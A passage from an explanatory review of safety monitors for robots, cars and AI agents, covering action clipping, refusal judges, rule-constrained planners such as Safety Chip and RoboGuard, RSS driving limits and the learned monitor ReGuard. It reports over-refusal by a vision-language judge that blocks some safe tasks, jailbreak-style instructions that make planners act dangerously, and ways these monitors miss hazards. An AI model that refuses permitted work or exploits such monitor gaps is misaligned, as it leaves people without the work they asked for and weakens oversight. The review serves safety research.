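Tests of this used four simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with limits on the position and speed of its joints. The limits came from the training demonstrations, so the model was never trained on an example that broke them. Even so, π0.5 stayed within them on only 48.1% of steps without enforcement. Every enforcement method raised this to 100%, but the methods differed in how many tasks the robot completed.

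| Model | No enforcement | Nearest permitted action | Clipping | ActSafeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.3% | 76.3% | 76.8% | 81.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 83.3% | 75.5% | 81.8% | 83.0% |

The gain over clipping is about five percentage points for π0.5 and one for Fast-WAM. An ablation suggests the training signal can matter much more. Ma and colleagues kept the scaling but prevented the model from learning how its output affected the scale factor. Success at placing a shoe under position and speed limits fell from 98% to 3%, while success at placing a cup under position limits alone fell only from 97% to 95%.

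ActSafeGuard requires retraining the agent, and people still have to specify the limits. The joint limits in these tests keep the robot's movements within the range of the demonstrations, but they don't prevent it from carrying water over a laptop.

### Allowing an action or holding the arm still

A keep-out region is most useful when the task is acceptable but there is a danger near the arm's path. *HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao et al., 2026) studies tasks that are dangerous in themselves, and pairs each with safe tasks that need nearly the same movement. For example, the arm puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the unsafe one. After training only on safe tasks, the model π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones.

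A keep-out region has little advantage over a block when the task itself should not be completed. If a robot arm is told to push a fork into a power strip, a region around the strip would leave the arm waiting at the region's edge. The arm may as well stop, as it would under a block.

Chen and colleagues tested a monitor in which a vision-language model receives the instruction, an image and a short description of the intended movement, and answers "allow" or "refuse". After a refusal, the arm holds still and may open its gripper. Each query takes about three seconds, so the monitor queries the model only at the start and then roughly every 20 steps.

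The judge refused 83% of the unsafe tasks and wrongly refused 14% of the safe ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but also refused a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. It missed every property hazard, such as throwing valuables in the bin.

These figures describe the judge's answers. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks the arm completed with the monitor running. If the judge's first answer stands and its errors are unrelated to the arm's skill, a rough estimate is that π0 would complete about 6% of the unsafe tasks instead of 33%, and about 31% of the safe ones instead of 36%.

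Training the model to refuse worked better in their tests. After training that included examples of refusals, π0 completed 4% of the unsafe tasks and still completed 36% of the safe ones. On a real arm, unsafe completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while safe completions barely changed, from 46.0% to 47.4%. In simulation, the remaining failures mostly involved pairs of tasks that look alike, such as handing a baby a harmless object and handing it a dangerous one.

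### Missing concepts and misread scenes

Forbidden regions enforce a judgement about danger that something else must make. Kim and colleagues note that a physical safety filter can't infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular context. A forbidden region above the bin could stop the arm from throwing away a wallet, but only after something has recognised that the wallet is valuable, which the judge in HazardArena failed to do. Other rules, such as not pouring coffee too fast, aren't about where the arm is.

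The regions are also only as accurate as the monitor's perception of the scene. Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS keeps the gripper from hitting the obstacle if it has identified the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the object and the gripper. The remaining collisions happened mainly because these assumptions failed. Sometimes AEGIS chose the wrong object or misplaced it, and sometimes it underestimated the object's size because its clean-up of the 3D points discards the farthest 20%. Other collisions involved the rest of the arm, which AEGIS leaves unprotected, as do the attention-guided filter and English and colleagues' method.

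Regions can also be too restrictive. An ellipsoid that is too large, or a region around a harmless object, may block the only route to the target and prevent the robot from finishing its task. If the attention-guided filter finds no permitted movement, it makes an emergency stop, which would leave a robot stuck holding a hot pan, just as the blocking rule did.

Another weakness of that filter is that it relies on the agent to identify the target. When the attention signal is unclear, the filter treats every object as an obstacle, including the one the arm needs to pick up. When the signal clearly points to the wrong object, the filter stops protecting that object just as the arm reaches for it. Kim and colleagues recommend that a monitor share no parameters with the agent, so that the two are less likely to make the same error.

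## Prohibitions turned into code and logic for robot planners

A filter that corrects one movement at a time can leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle, or push a gripper so far off course that it never returns to its task. In constrained planning, the planner receives the prohibition before it searches for a plan, so it considers only plans that comply. The monitor's main job is therefore to translate the prohibition into a form the planner can use.

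### Searching only what is permitted

A planning problem consists of a set of states X, the available actions, a starting state and one or more goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal. In constrained planning, the monitor supplies a set C of forbidden states, and the planner searches only

X′ = X \ C,

which means every state in X that isn't in C. It also drops any action that would start or end in a forbidden state. If an exhaustive search of X′ finds nothing, no permitted plan exists, and the robot can ask a person for help before it has moved at all.

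The states are positions when a robot is crossing a house, but when it is doing chores they are collections of facts, such as "the cup is on the table", and each action has preconditions and effects. Planners commonly read such problems in a language called PDDL. Its third version, PDDL3, lets a designer restrict whole sequences of states. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) gives the example of a rule that no block may ever rest on a fragile one.

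A monitor can also check a plan after the planner has finished it. In *SLoSa* (2026), a small language model writes the complete plan, and a verifier then tests it against the safety constraints. This catches the same violations, but the planner then has to come up with a better plan. If one plan in twenty complies, a planner that guesses independently each time needs twenty attempts on average.

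### A Python function for "don't"

*Don't Do That!* (Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues, 2025) presents STPR, a constrained planner for prohibitions stated in ordinary language. In one example, the owner of a cleaning robot with no temperature sensor tells it to stay away from a lit fireplace.

STPR gives a language model a description of the surroundings, the prohibition with any relevant numbers, and the first lines of a Python function, which the model completes. The function takes a point's coordinates and must return True if the point is forbidden. The model also writes a second function that gives a box around the forbidden region. STPR then picks random points in the box and keeps those for which the first function returns True, until it has 1,000 of them. It represents walls and furniture with points in the same way.

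An ordinary path search treats all these points as obstacles and discards any position within one robot radius of an obstacle. Seffo and colleagues used two search algorithms, A* and RRT*. A* explores a grid and returns the shortest route on it, or proves that the grid contains none. RRT* grows a tree of random positions, so it can't prove that no route exists, but it becomes less likely to miss one the longer it runs.

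With too few points, the robot could slip between them. Suppose the forbidden region is a cube with 2 m sides and the robot's radius is 20 cm. With 100 random points, there is a 66% chance that no point lies within 20 cm of a given position deep inside the cube. With 1,000 points, the chance is 1.5%. In the tests, 100 points were too few in two of four scenarios, while 1,000 were enough in all four. The search could avoid the problem by calling the Python function on each position directly, but Seffo and colleagues chose points because existing robot mapping software can use them.

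STPR also checks only the positions along a route, not the lines between them. It relies on the robot's local navigation software to avoid collisions between positions. This works for a wall, which the robot can sense, but the local software would also need the forbidden points to avoid a hidden hole.

### The same model as planner and as translator

The tests took place in a simulated house. For comparison, Seffo and colleagues showed two OpenAI models an annotated floor plan and asked them for the path directly. The table gives the share of ten runs that gave a correct answer, and the average time. STPR's figures are for A*, though RRT* was also correct every time.

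| What the robot must avoid | Correct answer | STPR | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A security camera's view | No route exists | 100%, 14 s | 0%, 34 s | 0%, 239 s |
| A hidden hole | A detour | 100%, 13 s | 100%, 25 s | 100%, 37 s |
| A kitchen with an animal in it | No route exists | 100%, 13 s | 0%, 24 s | 10%, 105 s |
| The heat of a fireplace | A detour | 100%, 18 s | 0%, 33 s | 10%, 110 s |

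The comparison isn't quite even, because the OpenAI models had to read the layout from a picture while STPR had exact coordinates. A better reason to separate translation from planning is that GPT-4o and o3-mini-high succeeded in all four scenarios when they wrote the Python function and A* did the search.

Most of STPR's time goes to the language model, which takes 12 to 16 seconds to write the function. The search takes less than two seconds, so a robot could replan quickly under a rule it already has. Unless the model is too small, the choice of model affects speed more than accuracy. OpenAI's o1-pro needed between two and a half and eight minutes per function, while a 34-billion-parameter coding model did as well in 12 to 17 seconds after small changes to the prompt. A model with 1 billion parameters failed every time.

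Each model either always worked or never did, so the ten runs add little evidence beyond the four scenarios themselves. In two scenarios, no permitted route existed, so a monitor that stopped the robot would have worked just as well. In the other two, a robot that stopped at the edge of the forbidden region would have abandoned a task it could have finished. The fireplace detour was 20.5 m, while GPT-4o's invalid path past the heat was 14.7 m.

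### Safety Chip and rules about order

Many rules are about the order of events instead of places. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, described an early monitor for such rules. A person writes each rule in English, and GPT-4 translates it into linear temporal logic, the kind of notation that designers of shields use. An expert then checks the formula. One rule in the experiments was "you have to enter living room before bathroom", which becomes

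¬bathroom W living room.

Here ¬ means "not" and W means "unless and until", so the robot stays out of the bathroom unless and until it has entered the living room. Another rule was that the robot must close the fridge if it has ever opened it:

G(fridge open → F fridge closed).

One rule is that whenever the fridge is open, it must eventually (F) be closed. No single action breaks this rule, so the monitor lets the robot leave the fridge open for a while, but it doesn't accept "done" as the next action until the fridge is closed. The monitor can therefore enforce some duties as well as prohibitions, as long as the planner keeps proposing actions.

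Software combines the formulas into an automaton, which checks after each action whether the robot can still satisfy every rule. If the planner's next action would break a rule, the monitor removes that action, and a language model explains the violation to the planner, which proposes another. For example, a robot in the kitchen has to reach the toilet, but it must enter the living room before the bathroom and the bedroom before the living room. It proposes the bathroom, then the living room, and each time the explanation tells it which room must come first. Its third plan, through the bedroom, complies. Yang and colleagues included the explanations because a planner that is told only that an action is unavailable is likely to choose a similar one. The method is closer to a verdict with feedback than to constrained planning, since the planner learns what is permitted by having its proposals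 rejected.

Yang and colleagues tested the monitor on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. Every task could be completed without breaking its rules. One set of rules covered only movement between four rooms, and the other also covered handling objects.

| Method | Success, room rules | Safety, room rules | Success, object rules | Safety, object rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
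| Rules in the planner's prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The last two rows differ only in whether an expert had corrected the formulas, so the difference between them is the effect of mistranslation. With room rules, mistranslation lowered success by 22 percentage points and safety by 16. The robot finished fewer tasks than it did with no rules.

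Unchecked formulas still did better than rules in the prompt. The paper counts a run as a success even if the robot broke a rule along the way, and it doesn't report how many runs were both successful and safe. But the table implies that with unchecked formulas, at least 60% of runs under room rules and at least 82% under object rules were successful and safe. With rules in the prompt, the share was at most 56% for either set of rules.

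Yang and colleagues also tried two tasks on a real four-legged robot, with up to ten rules. With expert-checked formulas, the robot succeeded in 98% of runs and broke no rules. With the rules in its prompt, it succeeded equally often but stayed safe in only 34% of runs, and in none with more than five rules. In three further tests where the rules contradicted the task, the monitored robot abandoned the task without breaking a rule, while the unmonitored planners carried on and broke the rules.

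### From general rules to one building

Safety Chip needs rules about particular rooms and objects. RoboGuard, the monitor in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), starts from general rules and works out what they require in the robot's current surroundings. The robot keeps a map of nearby places and objects and the connections between them. A language model reasons in writing about the rules and the map, then produces temporal logic formulas. It doesn't receive the user's instructions, so a user who has misled the robot's planner can't mislead this model in the same way.

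Suppose a general rule forbids blocking doorways, and the map contains one doorway. The formula could be

G ¬goto(doorway_1).

The formula means that the robot may not go to doorway 1 at any step. If the robot discovers another doorway, the model has to add a formula for it.

RoboGuard then checks the planner's proposal against the formulas. Its stated aim is to guarantee that the robot satisfies them while departing as little as possible from the user's request. If the user asks the robot to inspect the lobby, wait in the doorway and return to the charger, the closest compliant plan would skip the doorway and keep the other two steps. However, the paper's algorithm simply returns the proposed plan if it satisfies the formulas and returns the safety formulas if it doesn't. How much of the request the robot still carries out therefore depends on what it does with the formulas.

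RoboGuard's developers tested it in a simulator and on a real robot, including with instructions designed to make the planner behave dangerously. RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5% without lowering performance on safe tasks. A household comparison of six monitors, described below, tests RoboGuard independently.

Refusing dangerous requests outright would score equally well on these tests, so they don't show an advantage over blocking. Showing an advantage would require acceptable tasks for which the planner had proposed a dangerous plan.

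### Safe plans and unsafe movements

A robot can still break a rule while it carries out a plan that complies. One reason is that many planners check a path only at certain moments. Suppose a robot moves in a straight line from x = −1 to x = 1 as time t runs from 0 to 1, always at y = 0.1. An obstacle of radius 0.2 is at the origin. The squared distance from the robot to the obstacle's centre, minus the squared radius, is

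g(t) = (2t − 1)² + 0.1² − 0.2² = (2t − 1)² − 0.03.

The robot is clear of the obstacle when g is positive. If the planner checks only the times 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, it finds g positive at all four and accepts the path, even though g is −0.03 halfway through, when the robot is inside the obstacle.

Amiri, Didari and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* with a method called GlobMP. It builds the path from polynomials, so g is also a polynomial, and requires g to stay at or above zero over the whole interval. GlobMP alternates between smoothing the path and removing any violation the smoothing caused.

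In October 2026, the researchers compared it with ten diffusion planners, which start from random numbers and refine them into a path that resembles their training examples. The tip of a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal line while avoiding ten circular regions and staying between two boundaries. They added several of these restrictions only at planning time, and most of the 96 human demonstrations used for training violated them. The table gives results over 100 episodes for six of the methods.

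| Method | Reached the goal | Stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, with no constraints | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Gradient Guidance | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| SafeDiffuser-TVS | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Projected Diffusion | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| DiRecT | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| GlobMP | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Gradient Guidance nudges the path toward the permitted area during refinement, and SafeDiffuser-TVS applies barrier functions. Both reached the goal about as often as the best methods, but SafeDiffuser-TVS was hardly safer than a planner with no constraints. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) similarly reports that two diffusion planners usually reached the goal in mazes but often collided on the way.

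GlobMP's lead over DiRecT is less certain than it appears in the table. The 100 episodes all used one random seed. Over four seeds, GlobMP reached the goal in 0.97 of episodes and was safe in 0.865, so its safety rate on the other three seeds averaged about 0.84. Amiri and colleagues ran DiRecT on a single seed and call the two methods on par. GlobMP also took about 15 seconds to compute each new plan, compared with 4 for DiRecT.

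Most of DiRecT's failures happened after planning. Of its 819 plans, 815 satisfied every constraint. In 10 of its 13 unsafe episodes, every plan satisfied the constraints, but the arm didn't follow the plans exactly. A controller corrects differences between the arm's position and the plan, and the simulator limits how far the arm can move in one step. Where a plan passes very close to a forbidden region, a small tracking error is enough to put the arm inside it.

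The gap was wider in a maze with two forbidden regions, where each diffusion planner had ten runs. All of Gradient Guidance's plans avoided the regions, but the robot stayed out of them in only two runs. With another version of SafeDiffuser, all ten plans were safe, but the robot entered a forbidden region in every run.

The usual remedy is to plan a path that keeps a set margin outside each region, as GlobMP did in the maze. The robot used up as much as 60% of that margin but never entered a region, though this was a single run. A margin that is too wide can close a narrow passage. The narrowest passage in the robot-arm test was 6.1 cm wide, so a margin of more than about 3 cm on each side would have closed it.

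### Enforcing the wrong rule

All of these methods enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a translation that is too strict can produce rules that contradict each other and leave the planner with no solution, while one that is too loose can let the planner satisfy every formula with a plan that violates what the user meant.

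STPR's fireplace prompt shows how easily this could happen. It specifies a heat intensity of 1,000, a safe limit of 50, a "dissipation factor" of 0.5 and a hemispherical model of the heat, but not how heat decreases with distance. If the language model uses exponential decay, the heat at distance d is 1000e^(−0.5d), and the forbidden region extends 6.0 m from the fire. If it uses an inverse-square law scaled by the same factor, the heat is 500/d² and the region extends 3.2 m. Both functions run without errors. With the larger region, A* might correctly prove that no route exists, and the robot would abandon the task even though the owner would have accepted a route 4 m from the fire.

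Few of the papers measure translation errors directly. Safety Chip's results with unchecked formulas are the clearest evidence, and they show that errors can reduce both safety and task completion. When RoboGuard's trusted model wrote its formulas without reasoning first, failures rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, as the model missed some constraints and got others wrong. Even a perfect translation depends on the map, because the model can't write a formula for a doorway that the map leaves out.

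Amiri and colleagues separate choosing constraints from enforcing them. In their experiments with a two-armed humanoid robot, Claude Opus 5.5 chooses the constraints from one look at the scene before the robot starts, and GlobMP then keeps the robot's movements within them. If Claude chooses the wrong constraints, GlobMP still returns a movement that satisfies them. The robot did at least as well on all four tasks with this system as without it, but the trials measured task success, not harm, so they don't show how often Claude chose the wrong constraints.

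Yang and colleagues rely on an expert to catch mistakes, citing research which found that checking a temporal logic formula is easier than writing one, even for experts. Most robot owners can't read temporal logic or Python. A forbidden region is easier to check because software can draw it on a floor plan, where the fireplace's owner could see whether it extends 3 m or 6 m.

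## Speed and steering bounds in driving

Some monitors for cars limit acceleration, braking and steering, and leave the rest of the driving to the agent. They do this because a car at motorway speed can't wait for help when it has no permitted route, as a robot can before it starts moving. The car needs tens of metres to stop, another car may be close behind, and once it has stopped it may block the road.

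### A safe distance to the car ahead

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all at the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of such limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argue that no rule can keep a car out of every accident. On a busy motorway, any of the surrounding cars could swerve into it, and the only way to avoid that risk is not to drive. RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident, given reasonable assumptions about other drivers.

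For two cars in one lane, the worst reasonable case is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car then needs a gap of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at B at most.

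Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The minimum gap is therefore about 40.4 m.

When the gap becomes smaller than this, RSS restricts the rear car's acceleration. For half a second the car may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and after that it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The car always starts this response with enough room to complete it, so it never hits the car ahead as long as that car brakes no harder than assumed and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that these rules are safe and optimal along the direction of travel.

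The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 22.0 m |

More pessimistic assumptions about the front car cover more real emergencies but make the rear car more defensive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that treating every car ahead as stationary would prevent normal traffic flow, and want regulators to set the assumed values.

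Each nearby car sets an upper limit on the monitored car's acceleration, and the monitored car obeys the lowest. These limits can't contradict each other, because none of them requires the car to speed up. The robot caught between a wall and a forklift had no permitted speed because one of its constraints did require it to speed up. RSS avoids this conflict by making the rear driver responsible for the gap, so a car that follows every rule can still be hit from behind.

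A limit on acceleration can make a rear-end collision less likely than an emergency stop would. Suppose three cars are driving in a line at 20 m/s, with the last car 20 m behind the middle one. The last car brakes at 4 m/s², starting half a second after the middle car does. If the middle car brakes at 4 m/s², the minimum RSS requires, the gap between them shrinks to 10 m. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the last car hits it, because stopping in time would take an initial gap of 35 m.

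Intel publishes a software library that calculates RSS limits. According to Intel's *Design for Security*, the library returns three ranges of permitted acceleration: along the lane, to the left and to the right. The car's control system has to enforce these ranges, because the library doesn't operate the controls. The library can also serve as a plain checker, and Intel's *FAQ* lists both uses in the driving simulator CARLA.

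According to Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, the library restricts sideways movement when one of two cars travelling side by side drifts too close to the other. The cars are already too close lengthwise, but this is harmless until the sideways distance also becomes unsafe. The library never starts an evasive manoeuvre itself, because it has no information about where the free space is and could steer the car off the road. The planner may still brake harder or change lanes faster, as long as it stays within the restrictions and doesn't create another conflict.

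### Five rules on top of a neural network

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, August 2026) applies similar limits to TFv6, a neural network that drives using cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). TFv6 outputs a command u between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle), and a steering value. It also outputs the objects it has detected, a map of the scene from above and its planned path. The guard uses five fixed rules to turn these outputs and the radar data into bounds.

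Four of the rules cap u. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. The fifth narrows the steering range as the car speeds up, so that a sharp turn can't make it lose grip. Doubling the speed cuts the range to a quarter of its width, but never below a fixed minimum.

The red-light rule shows how a distance becomes a bound. If the stop line is d metres away and the car can brake at a, the highest speed from which it can still stop is

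v_stop = √(2ad).

The cap on u is (v_stop − v) / v_c, kept between −1 and 1, where v is the current speed and v_c is a constant that sets how strongly the rule reacts. For example, if the line is 20 m away, braking is 4 m/s² and v_c is 5 m/s, then v_stop is 12.6 m/s. A car travelling at 15 m/s gets a cap of −0.47, or roughly half of full braking. The guard applies a weaker restriction when its detection of a red light is uncertain.

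The guard then projects the network's command onto the permitted set. Because each rule bounds only one of the two numbers, the guard can do this by lowering u to the cap if necessary and clipping the steering to its range. When several rules bound the same number, the guard applies the most restrictive bound. For example, if the red-light rule caps u at −0.47 and the pedestrian rule caps it at −0.2, the guard applies the −0.47 cap, which satisfies both rules.

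The obstacle rule uses a version of the RSS distance, but only for objects in a corridor around the planned path, so a car parked at the kerb doesn't cause braking. If the network plans a path around an obstacle, the corridor narrows, because otherwise the guard could hold the car behind the obstacle indefinitely. The guard also brakes for solid objects that radar detects but the network doesn't recognise. In one test, the network accelerated toward a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard braked.

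### Fewer collisions and more delay

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in closed loop, so each command changed what the simulated car encountered next. Their main benchmark, Fail2Drive, has 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other uses unfamiliar ones. The table shows results without and with the guard on Fail2Drive and on a second benchmark of mostly familiar situations.

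| Routes | Completed cleanly | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, familiar | 93.3% → 92.3% | 90.2 → 86.7 |
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | 70.7% → 81.3% | 79.5 → 80.0 |
| Bench2Drive | 99.0% → 94.8% | 94.5 → 89 |

The guard improved driving where the network was likely to make mistakes and slightly worsened it where the network already drove well. The paper's headline gain of 15% is relative and corresponds to 10.6 percentage points on the unfamiliar routes. The figures for TFv6 without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while the researchers ran the guarded version themselves, so some of the difference could be variation between runs.

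Infractions changed as follows.

| Infraction | Share of routes without the guard | Share of routes with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a fixed part of the scene | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Timeouts, in which the car fails to finish the route in time, rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The guard can slow the car but can't plan a different route, so every intervention causes delay. The Driving Score starts from the distance covered and subtracts for infractions, so on unfamiliar routes the extra timeouts cancelled most of the benefit of fewer collisions and the score hardly changed.

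Some timeouts happened because the guard couldn't repair the network's plan. When the network planned to drive into the oncoming lane, no permitted command remained, so the guard stopped the car. The tests didn't include a monitor that stops the car at every violation, so they don't show how many more routes the car completed with bounds than it would have with blocking.

### When a stopped car causes harm

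Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as entirely different outcomes. That is reasonable for a car waiting at a junction, but a stop can also be dangerous. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the US road safety regulator had found a "pattern" of autonomous cars interfering with first responders and was demanding a solution from manufacturers. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) described the cars as physically impeding emergency services and putting lives at risk.

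If a car's monitor finds no permitted command, the car can stop and block the road. This might harm a patient in an ambulance several streets away, and a count of the car's own collisions would miss that harm. A benchmark that ends the run when the car stops will therefore make a monitor that causes such stops look safer than it is.

### States that can still be saved

In the driving experiment in *From Refusal to Recovery*, a simulated car cannot stop. It moves at a constant 10 m/s and has a turning radius of 12 m. The track is 60 m wide and has two round obstacles of radius 10 m. Every half-second, or every 5 m, a language model reads a description of the scene and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead.

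The monitor, ReGuard, estimates whether the car can still avoid a crash. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from the car to the nearest obstacle or track edge, with negative values for a car that has crashed or left the track. The safety value function is

V(s) = max over all ways of steering ( min over all future times ℓ ).

The inner part is the closest the car ever comes to a crash, and the outer part assumes that it steers as well as possible from now on. If V is negative, the car will crash whatever it does. The value of one action a, which leads to the next state s′, is

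Q(s, a) = min{ℓ(s′), V(s′)}.

Suppose the car is heading straight for the centre of an obstacle, with nothing else nearby.

| Distance to the obstacle | Clearance if the car turns as hard as it can | If it drives straight for another half-second |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 3.1 m | No crash yet |
| 7 m | −1.2 m, so it crashes | No crash yet |
| 2 m | −5.0 m, so it crashes | Crash |

When the car is 12 m from the obstacle, a monitor has to intervene, even though the impact is more than a second away. If the car drives straight for another half second, it will be 7 m from the obstacle, and even the hardest turn will end in a crash. The value of driving straight at 12 m is therefore −1.2.

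ReGuard is a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The scores that the model gives to its possible answers become estimates of Q. During training, each estimate moves toward

(1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max Q(s′, a′)},

where the maximum is over the next actions a′ and γ is 0.99. Setting γ slightly below 1 gives distant events a little less weight and lets standard learning algorithms solve the problem. For driving, the researchers added a term for reaching the goal, without which the car could stay safe by driving in circles. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card, compared with one hour for a version that received exact positions instead of text.

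### Replacing an action or ruling it out

ReGuard lets the agent's action through if its estimated Q is positive. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest Q.

A monitor could use the same estimates to emit a constraint by listing every action with a positive Q, as a shield does, and letting the agent choose. At 12 m from the obstacle, the list would contain "left" and "right" but not "straight". An agent that needed to go left could then do so, whereas ReGuard might send it right.

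The researchers first tested how well ReGuard drives alone, making every steering decision itself.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the track |
|---|---|---|
| Version with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Short-sighted policy trained on that version's actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Short-sighted policy trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
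| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two short-sighted policies learned from judgements of individual actions rather than from later outcomes. One did well because its judgements were based on the correct answers, which a designer normally wouldn't have.

ReGuard identified 99% of the actions from which it could recover the car, but only 56% of those from which it couldn't. For the other 44%, it wrongly predicted that it could recover and would have let the agent's action through.

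### A classifier that can only stop

The researchers then used ReGuard to correct three language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as they drove. For comparison, they built a classifier in the style of Llama Guard, because the original wasn't trained on driving. The classifier used the same 1-billion-parameter model as ReGuard and was trained on 200,000 examples, each labelled by whether the car crashed or left the track in the next step. When the classifier flagged an action, it could only stop, which ended the run.

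The classifier had the lowest failure rate with all three agents, but only because a run that ended early couldn't end in a crash. The agents completed no more tasks with it than they did without a monitor. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents, although the researchers had trained it only once.

Having the classifier hand control to a recovery policy instead of stopping barely improved success with either short-sighted policy, even the one that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone. In the example above, the classifier would raise no alarm at 12 m or 7 m, because driving straight doesn't cause a crash in the next half-second. It would raise the alarm at 2 m, when steering can no longer prevent a crash. Braking wouldn't prevent it either, since stopping from 10 m/s within 2 m takes 25 m/s², about three times the hardest braking in the RSS example. ReGuard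 learns its warnings and recovery actions together, so it tends to intervene while recovery is still possible.

ReGuard differs from the classifier both in looking further ahead and in being able to steer. The tests show that steering helps little without foresight, but they don't include a monitor with foresight that could only stop the car. With working brakes, such a monitor might prevent many of the same crashes, though the car would stop short of its goal. RSS relies on this combination of foresight and braking, with its formula supplying the foresight.

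### A shopping cart over budget

The second experiment applies the same idea to a simulated online shop. The agent can remove up to five items from a cart before checkout, and the total must not exceed $50. In one test, the cart contained seven items worth $469.89. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The third removal made the limit impossible to meet, because using the last two removals on the most expensive remaining items would still have left a total of $50.99. The agent finished at $118.98, while ReGuard finished at $40.94.

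A monitor that checked each step separately would not have flagged the removal of a $14.47 item from an over-budget cart. A safety value function can detect the problem because it depends on the best total still achievable at checkout.

The test had only eight starting carts. ReGuard met the budget with seven of them, and the three untrained Llama models met it with four or five. GPT-4o also met it with seven, without special training, so a stronger general model may do as well on a familiar task like this. ReGuard chose every removal itself, so the results don't show how well it would correct another shopping agent.

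### Advice to a simulated driver

In the third experiment, ReGuard can't steer and can only influence the driver through words. The driver is another language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One version simply receives the advice, while the other is told to follow advice only if it sounds urgent and otherwise to do something different.

When ReGuard gave advice at every step, the ordinary driver reached the goal in 84.9% of runs, compared with 82.4% when the untrained 1-billion-parameter model gave the advice. For the driver who needed urgency, success rose from 42.9% to 53.3%.

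ReGuard also gave advice only when it judged the driver's intended action unsafe. Here the comparison is with a driver who received no advice.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the track | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% → 64.2% | 54.7% → 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Needs urgency | 26.4% → 41.6% | 67.8% → 57.1% | 72.4% |

In both settings, the adviser's prompt already contained the correct steering action. The experiment therefore tests whether ReGuard can phrase a warning persuasively, but not whether it can work out what the driver should do. Some of the gain over the unadvised driver must come from supplying the correct action in the prompt. Even with that help, more than half of the runs with the reluctant driver failed. Correct advice therefore offers limited protection when the recipient can reject it, as with the pilots who didn't follow their collision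 advisories.

### What ReGuard needs

ReGuard learned by crashing repeatedly in a simulator that reported every failure correctly. *From Refusal to Recovery* notes that no reliable simulator of this kind exists for many tasks that software agents perform. The method also gives no formal guarantee, because its value function is a learned estimate.

The agents that ReGuard corrected were all small models that drove poorly without help, so they had a lot of room to improve. A more capable agent would probably gain less from the same monitor, and ReGuard's own driving errors would matter more whenever it took over.

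ReGuard also learns one fixed safety rule. A new rule, such as a different spending limit, may require more training. With RSS, an engineer can allow for a wet road by lowering the braking rate that the formula assumes.

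## Limits on the tool calls of software agents

Unlike ReGuard, a monitor that checks a software agent's tool calls needs only a new number in a rule to enforce a different spending limit. A tool call is a structured request that gives a tool's name and a value for each of its arguments, such as

send_money(recipient = "landlord", amount = 70).

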